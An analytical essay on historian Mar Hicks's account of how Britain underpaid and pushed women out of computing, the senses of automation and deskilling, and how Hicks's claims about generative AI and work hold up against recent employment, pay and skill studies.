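# Mar Hicks on labor, automation and deskilling, and the lessons for AI and work

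## Who Mar Hicks is and what the argument claims

Mar Hicks is a historian of technology and an associate professor at the University of Virginia's School of Data Science. They study how employers ranked and paid the people who ran, programmed and repaired early computers, and what became of the machines after those people left. Hicks's best-known book, *Programmed Inequality: How Britain Discarded Women Technologists and Lost Its Edge in Computing* (2017), describes how British government and industry pushed women out of computing and wrecked a national industry in the process. Since 2023 Hicks has applied the same reasoning to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, code or other content on request.

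Hicks came to the subject through a job. According to their website, they earned a Harvard degree in modern European history and then worked as a UNIX systems administrator in the university's department of electrical engineering and computer science, helping to keep shared computers running. Most of their co-workers were men, but all the supervisors were older women, who told the younger staff that the field used to have more women. In Illinois Tech Magazine's *The Fall of a Technology Empire* (2017), Hicks recalls wondering why "that gendered labor flip occurred". They pursued the question in a doctorate at Duke, then taught at the Illinois Institute of Technology before moving to Virginia. Their older publications carry the name Marie Hicks.

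Two articles from 2010 present much of the later book's argument in short form. "Only the Clothes Changed", by Hicks's own summary, explains why women's large numbers in early computing hurt their standing there. "Meritocracy and Feminization in Conflict" is about a British government that claimed to promote on merit while using sex discrimination to bring men into computer work. A third article, "Hacking the Cis-tem" (2019), is about transgender Britons who tried to correct their official records just as the government was computerizing them. *Your Computer Is on Fire* (2021), which Hicks edited with Thomas Mullaney, Benjamin Peters and Kavita Philip, is an essay collection that Hicks says connects the history of technology to present problems with high tech. Hicks's own chapter in it, "Sexism Is a Feature, Not a Bug", is the most convenient short statement of the whole argument. "Built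 to Last" (2020) is an essay on COBOL, the sixty-year-old programming language that American officials blamed when unemployment insurance systems failed during the pandemic.

Hicks turned to generative AI out of irritation at how fast it arrived. In the UVA School of Data Science's *Q&A*, Hicks recalled that companies, school districts and university administrators were all pressing people to use the new tools in 2023, and that "we skipped over critical conversations" about whether to adopt them. In response, Hicks and the historian Erik Linstrum organized a conference, "Rethinking the Inevitability of AI." David Gray Widder and Hicks then argued in *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate* (2024) that the damage from AI hype, including damage to workers, would outlast the hype.

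### The argument, step by step

Hicks tells the argument as a story and does not number its parts. In general form it runs like this:

1. Employers class work as low-skilled because of who does it.
2. Pay and recognition follow that classification, whatever skill the work takes.
3. Managers buy machines partly to get control over labor.
4. When the machines turn out to matter, managers push out the experienced people and bring in people they think fit to hold power.
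5. The system that the experienced people ran becomes fragile.

The chain starts with feminization, the process by which women come to fill a job, the job comes to count as women's work, and its pay and status fall. In the 2021 chapter, Hicks describes causation running in both directions. British managers saw early computer work as rote and close to factory labor, which made women seem suitable for it. Then, because women did it, the work was cheap. The Treasury made this second step explicit when it reasoned that women's lower pay had become the market rate for government computing. So the argument does not require that anyone first recognized the work as skilled and then decided to underpay it. Low opinions of machine work and of women reinforced each other. Hicks sees class prejudice here as well as sexism, because the managers looked down on anyone who worked with machines.

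The desire for control explains the timing. Employers were content to have women in computing while they saw computers as office equipment. By the 1960s, on Hicks's account, ministers had realized that computers could give them power over workflow, workers and even the shape of government. They did not think women should hold that kind of power or manage men.

Hicks's argument depends heavily on whether the work itself changed when men took it over. If programming had become a different, more managerial job, employers would have had a fairly ordinary reason to hire different people. Hicks denies that it did. "As computing rose in status, the work wasn't changing," they told Illinois Tech Magazine. The best evidence for this is that the men who took over often had no technical experience, and that women trained some of them. A critic's best approach would probably be to show that the new posts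 required abilities that the men had and the women lacked.

I-told-you-so versions of the argument tend to overreach when they claim that losing these workers made the system fragile, because the United States discriminated too and its computer industry flourished. Hicks answers that America had a far larger labor force, and more wealth after the Second World War, to cushion it from its own bad decisions. That seems plausible to me as history, but it implies that driving out experienced workers does the most harm where an employer has few others to call on. Anyone who applies the argument elsewhere has to check whether that is so.

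Hicks also claims that the exclusion of women was intentional. The chapter's title refers to the software distinction between a bug, which is a mistake, and a feature, which designers include on purpose. Hicks argues that British managers meant to keep computing power away from women and thought this would make computerization go smoothly, but did not plan the collapse that followed. A reader can accept the five steps and still doubt the claim about intent, because managers who excluded women out of habit would have lost the same programmers.

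### What "automation" can cover

Automation means having a machine do work that people did. In practice, it often changes who does the work, on what terms and how visibly. At least four different things can happen to the worker, and arguments about automation go wrong when people confuse them.

The clearest case of a machine replacing workers comes from the historian Jennifer Light, whose article *When Computers Were Women* (1999) is about ENIAC, the first American electronic computer. "Computer" was then a job title. Nearly two hundred young women worked on the project under that title, performing ballistics calculations during the Second World War, and six of them went on to program the machine that would, in Light's words, "take their name and replace them". The machine took over the calculating, but programming it was new and difficult work that began as feminized clerical labor. Wartime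 writers praised women for entering technical fields but played down the complexity of their work and classed the jobs as subprofessional. Light documented this unrecognized skill in American computing eighteen years before *Programmed Inequality*. Hicks cites the article and goes further by following the consequences for the employer and the industry as well as for the women.

Another worker can replace them, as in the main British story, where untested men took jobs that experienced women could already do. The labor historian Jason Resnikoff found something similar across postwar American industry, in car plants, meatpacking, coal mines, docks and offices. In Rosemary Feurer's interview with him, *Jason Resnikoff's essay on QWERTY & the Neuter Keyboard* (2021), Resnikoff says that the Ford Motor Company officially coined the word "automation" in 1947, and that he sees no major material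 difference between automation and what earlier generations had called mechanization. Firms did lay people off, but for the most part other workers took their place, "now working harder and under worse conditions than before". Occasionally the number of people in a supposedly automated job went up. Resnikoff is generalizing about several industries over decades, and his claim allows for cases where machines did take over the work. But his evidence comes from outside computing and from another country, so the pattern is not unique to the British Civil Service.

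The same work can also continue at lower pay or status. Widder and Hicks predict this for some workers under generative AI, whose wages may stagnate or fall "owing to the threat, however empty," that a machine will replace them. This can happen even if the machine works poorly, as long as workers believe it can do their jobs or fear that their employer believes it.

Finally, the work can become hidden labor, which is human work that a technology depends on but that buyers or users do not see, or that official records omit. Resnikoff's essay on typing gives an example. For most of the twentieth century, male managers regarded typing as women's work and would not do it, although employers had tried for years to make them take on clerical tasks. Resnikoff argues that this changed because the women's movement abolished the secretary's role as "office wife". Employers could then put desktop computers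 in front of managers, who did the typing themselves, though many believed that the machine had freed them from it. One manufacturer even sold a device called the Microwriter, with an unfamiliar set of keys, on the promise that its user did not type at all but wrote "into type".

These outcomes don't all show up in the same data. A count of jobs will show when machines replace workers, but it can miss when one worker replaces another, which appears only in records of who holds the job. Falling pay appears in wage data. Hidden labor may not appear in any record, which is part of what makes it hidden.

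The slogan that automation hides workers instead of replacing them serves as shorthand for Hicks's view. It appears in neither the 2021 chapter nor the 2024 essay, so it is safer to treat it as a reader's paraphrase than as a quotation. It is half right. Hicks does write that the work of Britain's wartime women was "hidden and largely unremarked upon for decades after the war", and the publisher's summary of *Programmed Inequality* calls women "a hidden engine of growth in high technology". But the women in the book were also replaced by men. A more accurate summary would be that automation often changes who does the work and hides some of the people doing it.

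### Three senses of deskilling

"Deskilling" needs the same treatment, because people use the one word for three different losses.

- A job comes to need less skill. With AI, Communications of the ACM notes, people with little training can perform work that used to take expertise, which drives wages down.
- A job's skill goes unrecognized. One description of Britain's early computer workers had them "tending" machines that they in fact programmed, tested and repaired.
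- An organization loses its skilled people. The British government forced out experienced women and trained young men, most of whom left for other work within a year.

In *Programmed Inequality*, Hicks mostly uses "deskilling" for the second and third of these losses, unrecognized skill and lost people. They describe computer work as "constructed as feminized and deskilled despite its apparent complexity", meaning that the work still took skill but employers didn't credit it. Near the end of the book, Hicks says the state harmed the labor market "through deskilling women technologists", which refers to what happened to trained people, not to jobs becoming simpler.

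A different definition of deskilling has since become associated with Hicks. In Briefly's excerpt of the text around Fast Company's interview *Historian Mar Hicks on why nothing about AI is inevitable* (2025), deskilling reduces "the level of competence required to do a job" and drives out knowledgeable workers, leaving "brittle infrastructure" behind. This conflates simplifying jobs with losing knowledgeable workers. The lines appear to be the interviewer's introduction, since the same passage later presents Hicks in the third person, so they are not a reliable source for Hicks's own definition. The concern about brittle infrastructure does match the book.

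The claim that jobs come to need less skill has a longer history and is mainly associated with Harry Braverman. In 1974 he revived labor process theory, the study, begun by Marx, of how managers use technology to control work and divide up skill. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) traces the reasoning. An employer who pays a wage buys someone's capacity to work for a set number of hours. The employer's profit depends on how much work gets done in those hours, which the wage doesn't settle, so managers need control. Braverman argued that they get it by separating conception from execution, so that managers keep the planning and design while workers receive narrow, repetitive steps. The model for this was Frederick Taylor's time-and-motion studies, which broke tasks into measured movements and prescribed the best way to do each. Workers who know only one step need less training,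 cost less, and lose control of the process as a whole.

The main objection is that technology can raise skill as well as lower it, sometimes with the same tool. A review in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013) gives the example of programming languages such as Fortran and COBOL. They looked like deskilling because they might let managers replace expensive programmers with cheaper ones, but people also expected them to help skilled programmers deliver working software on time. Qin and Cheon recount that other critics thought Braverman romanticized craft work and portrayed workers as too passive. Andrew Friedman pointed out that managers sometimes get more from employees by giving them leeway, a strategy he named "responsible autonomy". Michael Burawoy found that workers in a machine shop turned their quotas into a game and took satisfaction in winning it. If Friedman and Burawoy are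 right, even managers who strongly want control may have no reason to deskill a job.

Hicks shares Braverman's interest in control but does not need his claim about skill. In the British case, they write, "the complexity of the work did not suddenly change", though its perceived worth did. The objection that technology can raise skill therefore does little to weaken Hicks's argument. But I think admirers of the argument sometimes forget that a history in which the work stayed hard cannot be evidence that a new technology will make work easy. Anyone who claims that generative AI will make jobs less skilled must support that with evidence from generative AI.

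Hicks also doesn't treat easier work as a harm in itself. In *Built to Last* they defend COBOL, a language that made programming easier to enter, against programmers who despised it partly because it threatened their prestige. Hicks's complaint is about maintenance. They write in the same piece that looking after infrastructure "means paying for people, not just for products".

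## How Britain underpaid, overlooked and pushed out its computer workers

In the 1950s the British government was the country's largest user of computers, and women did most of the work of running them. The Civil Service put these women in separate job classes called the Machine Grades. Megan Finn explains in a review of *Programmed Inequality* that these grades paid less than others and offered little chance of promotion. In 1946 the Civil Service had dropped its rule that women must resign when they married, but it built the new grades around the assumption that they would leave anyway. Because machine operators were cheap to employ, departments had a reason to reorganize other work so that operators could do it.

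### Pay

The few men in these grades earned more for the same duties. John Gilbey's review of *Programmed Inequality* gives the 1953 pay scales for senior machine operators as £460 to £570 a year for men and £385 to £460 for women, so the women's maximum was the same as the men's minimum.

Women in the unions had campaigned for equal pay for decades, and in 1955 the government began to phase it in. But Hicks explains that the plan applied only where men and women held identical job titles, not where their work was merely similar. *Women Computers & Typists*, a web page about women at the British Tabulating Machine Company, quotes the book's figure that equal pay left 54% of women civil servants no better off because they worked in women-only grades. The largest group of them worked in the Machine Grades, which then became known as the "Excluded Grades".

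The Treasury's market-rate argument for leaving them out went roughly like this:

1. Equal pay means raising women to the men's rate for the job.
2. Hardly any men do machine work, so the government almost never pays the men's rate.
3. The rate it does pay, the women's, has therefore become the market rate.
4. So women in the Machine Grades already earn what the job is worth.

The Treasury's argument was circular, because it cited the result of its own pay policy as evidence that the policy was fair. The women's wage was the usual wage because the country's largest computer user paid it to nearly everyone who did the work, and had filled the grades with women partly because they were cheap. The Treasury also had a ready alternative, since *A Feature, Not a Bug* (Hicks, 2017) reports that higher male pay scales for the same work still existed.

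Private firms also paid women less. In *Britain's Sexist Campaign to Sell Computers*, Hicks quotes the chief accountant of a paper bag manufacturer, who in 1965 urged managers to hire women clerks wherever possible because they cost less and "may be just as good" as men. The Treasury could have pointed to such firms, but they don't support its argument. If employers everywhere pay women less for equally good work, the outside wage measures what women will accept when they have few other options.

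Two civil servants' experiences help separate the effect of sex on pay from the effect of skill. In the late 1950s, Hicks reports, one of the first civil servants to come out at work as a trans man got an immediate raise because his employer now recognized him as a man. Managers advised a trans woman to hide or delay her transition so that her pay would not fall. Neither had become better or worse at the job, though two cases are too few to establish a general pattern.

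Underpaying women saved money, at least at first. Brock (2018), in *Women, Gender, Sexuality, and Computing History*, notes that computerization would have cost far more in direct wages if men, who expected careers, had done the work. If Hicks is right, the government's mistake was to count that saving but ignore the loss of experienced people.

### Recognition

Computer makers had their own reasons to play down what these women knew. Managers about to spend a fortune on a machine did not want to hear that it also needed expensive staff. In the late 1960s, Business Mechanisation Limited advertised a small office computer, SUSIE (for Stock Updating and Sales Invoicing Electronically), as operated by "a typist — not highly paid programmers and controllers". The same advertisement mentioned that the typist could program it, and Hicks points out that SUSIE came with a 130-page programming manual.

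The manual proves that someone had to program SUSIE, but not that the typist always did, since a buyer might have brought in help. The all-women demonstration teams at International Computers and Tabulators (ICT), then one of the main British manufacturers, are clearer evidence that women who operated computers also programmed them. They ran the machines at trade shows, where their presence was meant to make computers look easy to staff, and after a sale they often wrote the customer's programs.

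Andrina Wood is an even better example, because her employer published the facts. In 1958 British Tabulating Machines, one of the firms that became ICT, sent her around the world to demonstrate its new general-purpose computer. In Australia she showed it at two exhibitions and supervised the training of local staff. Near the end of its article about her, the company magazine added that she had written all the programs for the demonstrations before she left. She was still employed as a computer operator, and the company evidently saw nothing odd about an operator who programmed.

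The effect of the advertising is harder to judge. Hicks (2010), in *Only the Clothes Changed*, argues that it both reflected and helped shape women's position as low-cost, unskilled workers. It is easy to accept that the advertising reflected their position, but showing that it helped shape it would require evidence that managers who saw the advertisements treated their staff differently. Low pay in the Machine Grades also predated SUSIE. Job titles had a more direct effect. Equal pay and promotion in the Civil Service both depended on them, so a woman who programmed under the title of operator had no claim to a programmer's pay or prospects.

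### Exclusion

*Programmed Inequality* opens with an unnamed woman who, in 1959, was programming, operating and testing the computers in a major government computing center. She ran the center in all but title. Her managers gave her two new hires to train, both men with no computer experience. When the training ended about a year later, the managers promoted the men to management and demoted her to an assistant's post below them.

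She lost her job even though the work still existed and had not been automated. She had taught the men their skills, and her superiors credited her with "a good brain and a special flair" for computer work. But they wrote that they thought a woman unsuitable for a post in which she might manage men. Hicks also found them speculating about when she would marry, in the hope that this would solve the problem of what to do with her.

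During the 1960s the Civil Service created a new class of computer posts tied to management and barred women in the former Machine Grades from applying. It wanted young men on their way to senior jobs, who would manage staff as well as machines and advise on policy. Few such men knew anything about computers, so the government lowered the technical standard for entry.

The plan failed to meet its own aims. Ambitious young men saw computing as a backwater, still tainted by its association with machinery and women's work, so most of the people the government paid to train left within a year. According to Boeva (2019), in *Marie Hicks. Programmed Inequality*, some of them went to the private sector. Meanwhile, the government turned away women who already had the skills. They left through demotion, turnover or pressure to marry and "retire" before thirty, about the age when promotion stopped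 for them anyway.

When the shortage became severe in the mid-1960s, the Civil Service let a number of women into the higher technical grades, but only from its white-collar office grades, not from the Machine Grades. By mid-1967 the shortage had eased, and managers went back to preferring men. They had accepted women in these posts when they had to, which undermines any claim that the work required a man. Hicks treats the exclusion of machine operators, even in an emergency, as a class barrier. Managers may also have wanted people who knew how a government office worked. The two motives are hard to tell apart, because the Civil Service had given machine operators little chance to gain that experience.

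Stephanie Shirley's career is the best evidence that the missing programming skill was still available. She worked at Dollis Hill, the Post Office research station where engineers had built Colossus, the wartime codebreaking computer. She was repeatedly turned down for promotion and eventually learned that men were resigning from her promotion board to avoid deciding her case. In 1962 she started a software company, Freelance Programmers, from home. She advertised in *The Times* for "retired programmers (female)", meaning women who had left work to marry or have children. When letters signed "Stephanie" got no answers, she began signing them "Steve".

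Government departments and large companies then hired her staff to write programs they could not write themselves. Ann Moffatt led the team that programmed the flight recorder for the supersonic airliner Concorde, working at her kitchen table with a baby beside her. Programmers could work from home because computer time was so expensive that they wrote most code on paper. Moffatt later became the company's technical director, in charge of more than 300 home-based programmers.

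Shirley's company shows that employers were paying for the work of women they would not have promoted, and its unsuccessful applicants suggest that many more such women were available. But because Shirley could choose among several applicants for each place, we can't infer from her company how the average machine operator would have done in a senior post.

### From a labor shortage to a single company

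So far, Hicks's argument is that an employer damaged its own workforce. In the book's subtitle, Hicks goes further and claims that Britain "lost its edge in computing" as a result. Hicks's fullest short account of this claim is the magazine essay "How To Kill Your Tech Industry", reprinted in Donestech's *Libro de Marie Hicks*.

By the late 1960s, institutions from the Bank of England to the Atomic Energy Authority depended on computers, and the government could not find enough of the men it wanted to run them. It would not go back to a mostly female workforce, so it planned to reduce the number of workers it needed by using very large central mainframes, which would allow a small technical staff to do the nation's computing. To get these machines, the Ministry of Technology pushed the main surviving British manufacturers to merge, creating International Computers Limited (ICL) in 1968. The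 government funded ICL's research and promised to buy its computers, and in return gained a large say in what the company built.

ICL concentrated on the 2900 series, an advanced mainframe line, and neglected its smaller machines, which sold better. Customers were moving toward smaller, less centralized systems. Hicks says that by the time the 2900 arrived, neither the government nor anyone else wanted it. ICL by then made up most of the British computer industry, so its failure brought down the rest. Hicks describes the industry as "all but extinct" by 1974.

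Abram, the editor of the Archives of IT, writes in the short history *ICL a British flagship* that ICL launched the 2900 in 1974, two years late. Customers' rejection of the machine therefore can't have killed the industry by that year. According to Abram, ICL then grew by about 20% a year for the rest of the decade. It lost £18.7 million in 1981, came to rely on Fujitsu's chip technology, and kept its name until 2002. Hicks also writes that the government quickly withdrew its promised support, but Abram lists £40 million in loan aid under one government, a 25% public stake under the next, and loan guarantees under Margaret Thatcher.

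ICL grew in Abram's account, but it relied heavily on public-sector buyers. One former employee recalled that many of them resented having to buy from ICL and had constant technical trouble, so its growth is weak evidence that its products were good. Even so, "extinct by 1974" is wrong if taken literally. Hicks (2009), in *Compiling Inequalities*, the doctoral dissertation behind the book, used a better marker: IBM's takeover of the British market and the sale of the last major British manufacturer to Fujitsu.

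A smaller problem concerns the punch operators' strike, which Hicks describes just before the merger. The strike, by the women who entered data for the new value added tax system, halted the whole project and showed how much the state depended on its lowest-paid computer workers. But it can't have prompted the merger, because Britain did not introduce the tax until 1973.

### Rival explanations

One explanation for the merger that created ICL doesn't involve computer staff. *The Industrial Reorganisation Corporation and the 1968 reorganisation of British manufacturing* (2019), a government history post that draws on research by Roy Edwards and Anthony Gandy, describes a Labour government that was convinced British firms were too small and unspecialized to export, and so set out to create national champions. In 1968 alone it backed three combinations: British Leyland in cars, with 250,000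 employees; the General Electric Company's takeover of English Electric, with 230,000; and ICL, with 35,000, which became the largest computer firm outside the United States. The post criticizes the government's "blind faith" that size would make firms competitive.

The same policy merged car makers, which had nothing to do with a shortage of programmers, and it would probably have produced something like ICL even if the Civil Service had kept every woman it trained. Science Museum Group's *International Computers Limited* gives the aim as a British industry able to compete with manufacturers like IBM, which fits the policy and doesn't mention staffing.

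A narrower form of Hicks's argument could still hold. Staffing worries may explain why officials wanted machines as large as the 2900, even if they were not the reason for merging the firms. But the 2900 also has a more ordinary possible explanation. ICL had inherited two incompatible product ranges, Abram explains, and a working party recommended a new one that customers of both could move to. Government papers in which officials asked for big mainframes *because* they would need fewer programmers would settle much of the question. Without such papers, the labor shortage is only a plausible influence on the design.

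IBM beat nearly all its competitors. The American industrial giants General Electric and RCA gave up making computers in 1970 and 1971, and British Civil Service hiring rules cannot explain why. A former ICL sales manager told the Archives of IT that big financial institutions preferred IBM because they felt safer with the larger company, and better-staffed government computer rooms would not have changed their minds.

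The effects of a small home market and American military spending are harder to judge. ICL's dependence on the public sector suggests that it lacked enough private customers at home, and Hicks's dissertation lists the failure to create a global market for British machines among the causes of decline. Hicks also notes that the American and British armed forces both funded early computers heavily. The important questions for this dispute are how much more military money American firms received and how far it lowered their costs, and a study of Civil Service staffing can't answer them.

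Hicks answers the American comparison by saying that the United States had more workers and more wealth to absorb its mistakes. This answer has the same problem, because the two countries also differed in market size, military budgets and the presence of IBM. Nobody can tell from comparing only two countries which difference mattered most.

Historians and reviewers disagree about how much of the larger claim to accept. The LEO Computers Society, which preserves the history of an early British business computer, praises the research in its notice *Hicks, Mar (2017) ‘Programmed Inequality’* but calls the thesis in the book's title "at best dubious", without giving reasons. Brock is more measured and calls the waste of women's work a contributing factor, if not the single cause. Reid (2007), in *The rhetoric of Americanisation*, explains government policy differently, arguing that fear of falling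 behind America shaped what both officials and manufacturers did. Reid also complains that Martin Campbell-Kelly's standard business history of ICL has too little about how society and technology affected each other. If that is fair, the business histories have mostly left Hicks's explanation untested rather than refuting it.

Hicks's earliest explanation of the decline, in the 2009 dissertation, is the most careful. It says that several factors were responsible, including American competition, and that labor problems were a "critical, and unrecognized, stumbling block". The evidence supports that claim. *Programmed Inequality* (2017) goes further, saying in a passage Finn quotes that the state's actions "destroyed the British computer industry". This is true only if the labor shortage determined what ICL built and ICL's products mattered more than IBM's strength.

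The organization Hicks knows best, the Civil Service, also differs from the industry that declined, because it used computers rather than making them. Outside government, women's experiences varied more. *Women at the console* covers early computing at Manchester University and at Ferranti, the local firm that sold the university's machine commercially. Mary Lee Woods discovered that Ferranti was paying her less than male programmers, asked for equal pay and got it. Audrey Bates, who had also programmed at Ferranti, took her skills to Toronto and then had a long career in the United States. Cicely Popplewell stayed at the university until the mid-1960s and left without fanfare. These few careers can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that pay in the new occupation of programming was more negotiable than in the Machine Grades.

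### Who took the work

Government computing needed more people through the 1960s than managers could find, and the managers gave the better jobs to men. Machines were not the main reason women in the Machine Grades lost their posts. Many women remained in data entry at low pay. Others worked for Shirley, whose home-based workforce was hidden labor. She played a tape of typing sounds during telephone calls so that clients would not hear her son.

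Officials did eventually look to machines to save labor, if Hicks is right about why they wanted the big mainframes. By then they were short of workers, largely because they refused to hire certain people.

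## How Hicks's claims about generative AI and jobs fare against the evidence

British civil servants pushed out women whose work still needed doing, and no machine of the 1960s could do it without people like them. Generative AI may be able to do the work without the people it displaces, but Hicks's best-known claims about AI and jobs depend on the assumption that it often can't.

### What the claims are

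Widder and Hicks's 2024 essay deals with labor mostly in one paragraph. There they predict that the threat of replacement, "however empty", will lower pay and that some workers will have less scope in their jobs, but they do not forecast mass unemployment. The replacements would be "poor facsimiles" of the workers. Widder and Hicks think creative workers are especially at risk, and they cite the illustrator Molly Crabapple, who expects editors to choose fast, cheap generated pictures over original work even if demand for the best human art holds up.

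The essay makes the stronger claim that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in many cases "fail to automate the labor" that chief executives said they could, and often make employees less productive. It cites a Forbes article about a survey in which 77% of employees said AI had added to their workload and hampered their productivity. That was weak support for such a general claim even in 2024.

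Briefly's excerpt from Fast Company's interview with Hicks, published on August 21, 2025, includes lines about deskilling and "brittle infrastructure". These are probably the interviewer's words, but they are worth testing too.

### Jobs

The best current evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist with. Because exposure does not measure job losses, they examined how employment in each group changed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

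Since 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grown about 10% in the other three. The exposed jobs now have 19% fewer young workers than they would if they had kept pace with the others. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

A caption in Jacobin's *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026), an extract from a book by Garrison Lovely, cites a 16% fall "in just over a year". That figure appears to come from an earlier version of the Stanford study, which measured the decline relative to less exposed jobs, after adjusting for shocks to particular firms.

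Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell, and by at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. American employers have kept their experienced staff and taken on fewer beginners, which is almost the reverse of what happened in Britain, where the Civil Service drove out experienced women and recruited beginners.

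Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. When they account for how many workers in each occupation have degrees, the shortfall in the most exposed jobs falls from about 18 percentage points to 9. That drop is hard to interpret, because chatbots are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The gap by 2024 was also 13 points in the payroll sample but 2 in a national census survey. Exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic and fell back before ChatGPT existed, but they had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and kept falling afterward. The losses are also greatest in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI rather than work through them with it. AI probably caused part of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

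Danish records seem to contradict this. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, such as software development, customer support and journalism. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after the tools arrived. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data rule out an effect larger than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut jobs or hire fewer young people than other workplaces.

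The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Humlum and Vestergaard also find that young people's employment has fallen in exposed Danish occupations, but that the firms using chatbots did not account for the decline. Their records end in December 2024, eighteen months before the Stanford data do, and the American gap has widened since then.

The studies also make different comparisons. The Stanford economists compare more exposed occupations with less exposed ones, while the Danish study compares AI users with non-users within exposed occupations. If employers who have not adopted AI stopped hiring juniors because they expected to adopt it soon, the lost jobs would show up in the Stanford comparison but not in the Danish one. The same pattern would appear if something other than AI were hurting young office workers everywhere.

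Hiring freezes based on expectations would fit Hicks's argument well. In *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI*, Doctorow (2026) says the danger is a bubble that depends on convincing bosses to replace workers with systems that can't do what the salesmen promise. Payroll records can't show whether a manager was right about AI or fell for a sales pitch. But job losses are larger where people hand tasks over to AI, which suggests that some of the substitution is real.

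### Pay and scope

Pay is the better test of the 2024 essay, because the essay's prediction about wages doesn't require AI to take anyone's job. The Danish result doesn't refute that prediction, because a threat of replacement would affect people who don't use chatbots as well as people who do. If the threat held down pay across a whole occupation, the pay of users and non-users would still look alike and the measured effect would be zero.

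Comparing occupations avoids this problem, and the Stanford data show little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay grew slightly more slowly in more exposed jobs. Among young new hires, starting pay had no obvious relationship to exposure. These figures leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares, and employers are often slow to change salaries, so an effect could be hidden or still to come. But by mid-2026 there was no sign that either an empty threat or a real one had substantially cut pay among full-time employees.

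Illustrators may be doing worse. Neither study can test the essay's most specific prediction, because many illustrators freelance and so don't appear in payroll records, and illustration is not among the 11 occupations in the Danish study.

A Danish survey gives little support to the prediction that jobs will shrink in scope. In it, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. About 8% had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, rising to roughly 17% where employers promoted the tools. Jobs in the surveyed occupations seem to have changed more than they shrank. Some workers may have lost the parts they liked best, but the survey doesn't show whether they did.

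### Skill

The best-known evidence on whether AI reduces the skill a job requires is a study of customer-support agents by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, which found that novices gained most from the AI tool. This could be deskilling, since employers have less reason to pay for experience if beginners with a chatbot nearly match veterans, but it could also be good for the beginners. In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to change occupation, most often into IT support and clerical work, where formal credentials matter less. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. People who change jobs successfully may differ from those who stay, so the difference can't all be attributed to chatbots.

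Whether the veterans lose out depends on which tasks AI takes over. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite David Autor and Neil Thompson's argument that automating the easy parts of a job leaves work that requires more expertise, so fewer people can do it and wages may rise even as employment falls. By the same argument, automating the expert parts lets more people do the remaining work, so wages may fall. Both could be happening at once, which would help explain why average pay has barely moved.

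Workers can also lose skills they already have. This differs from all three senses of deskilling in Hicks's argument, because the job still needs the skill and the organization still employs the worker. In the most cited example, Polish endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they used AI routinely. Afterward, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats such results as a reason for further research. A simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes over the same period.

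A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The less experienced doctors found sizable polyps in 31.9% of procedures before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. Once the researchers adjusted for differences among patients, the change from the first period to the last was negligible. Experienced doctors' results hardly changed throughout.

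The Norwegian study covered only thirteen doctors, and some of the less experienced ones did very few procedures in the last period. Comparing it with the Polish study is still informative, though only as a rough check, because the two counted different kinds of growth. The Polish figures imply that the odds of finding a growth fell by about 27%, whereas the Norwegian results make a fall of more than 18% unlikely. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later performance among doctors who trained with AI, but it covered only six.

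All three studies concern software that spots polyps on a screen, which is not generative AI. Closer to Hicks's subject, Communications of the ACM reports that law students who used chatbots and similar tools were more prone to critical errors. It also describes a 2025 survey in which knowledge workers said generative AI made tasks feel easier, but the researchers found that they were handing problem-solving over to the system. These findings give reason to worry about learning, but they don't show that people lost skills they once had.

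There is even less evidence on whether organizations are losing their skilled people. Some firms have made large cuts. The Baffler reports that Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, announced over four thousand layoffs, close to half the workforce. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Hyman and others with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated Californians in jobs exposed to AI, but their own data show experienced workers mostly staying where they are. If infrastructure does become brittle, it will more likely happen slowly, because firms that don't hire beginners now will have fewer people with ten years' experience later. That would be a loss of skilled people in Hicks's sense, but none of these studies can detect it yet.

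### Work the records miss

The new tasks in the Danish survey include checking AI output for quality and compliance, and fitting AI tools into existing routines. Some of these tasks went to people who had never used a chatbot. Official records of hours and earnings do not show this work, so it counts as a mild form of hidden labor. It may also involve unrecognized skill, since average pay did not rise. Confirming that would require evidence on how difficult the checking is and whether employers consider it when they decide on pay and promotion.

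Other hidden workers, further from the office, include data labelers, who tag the examples that models learn from, and remote staff, who help driverless cars out of situations the software can't handle. In *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, Merchant (2026) includes the people behind Waymo's cars among his newsletter's subjects. Such workers show that a system sold as automatic still needs people, but it may still save labor, because one remote worker might look after many cars. Using driverless cars as evidence for Hicks would require comparing the number of staff per car and their pay with those of the drivers they replace.

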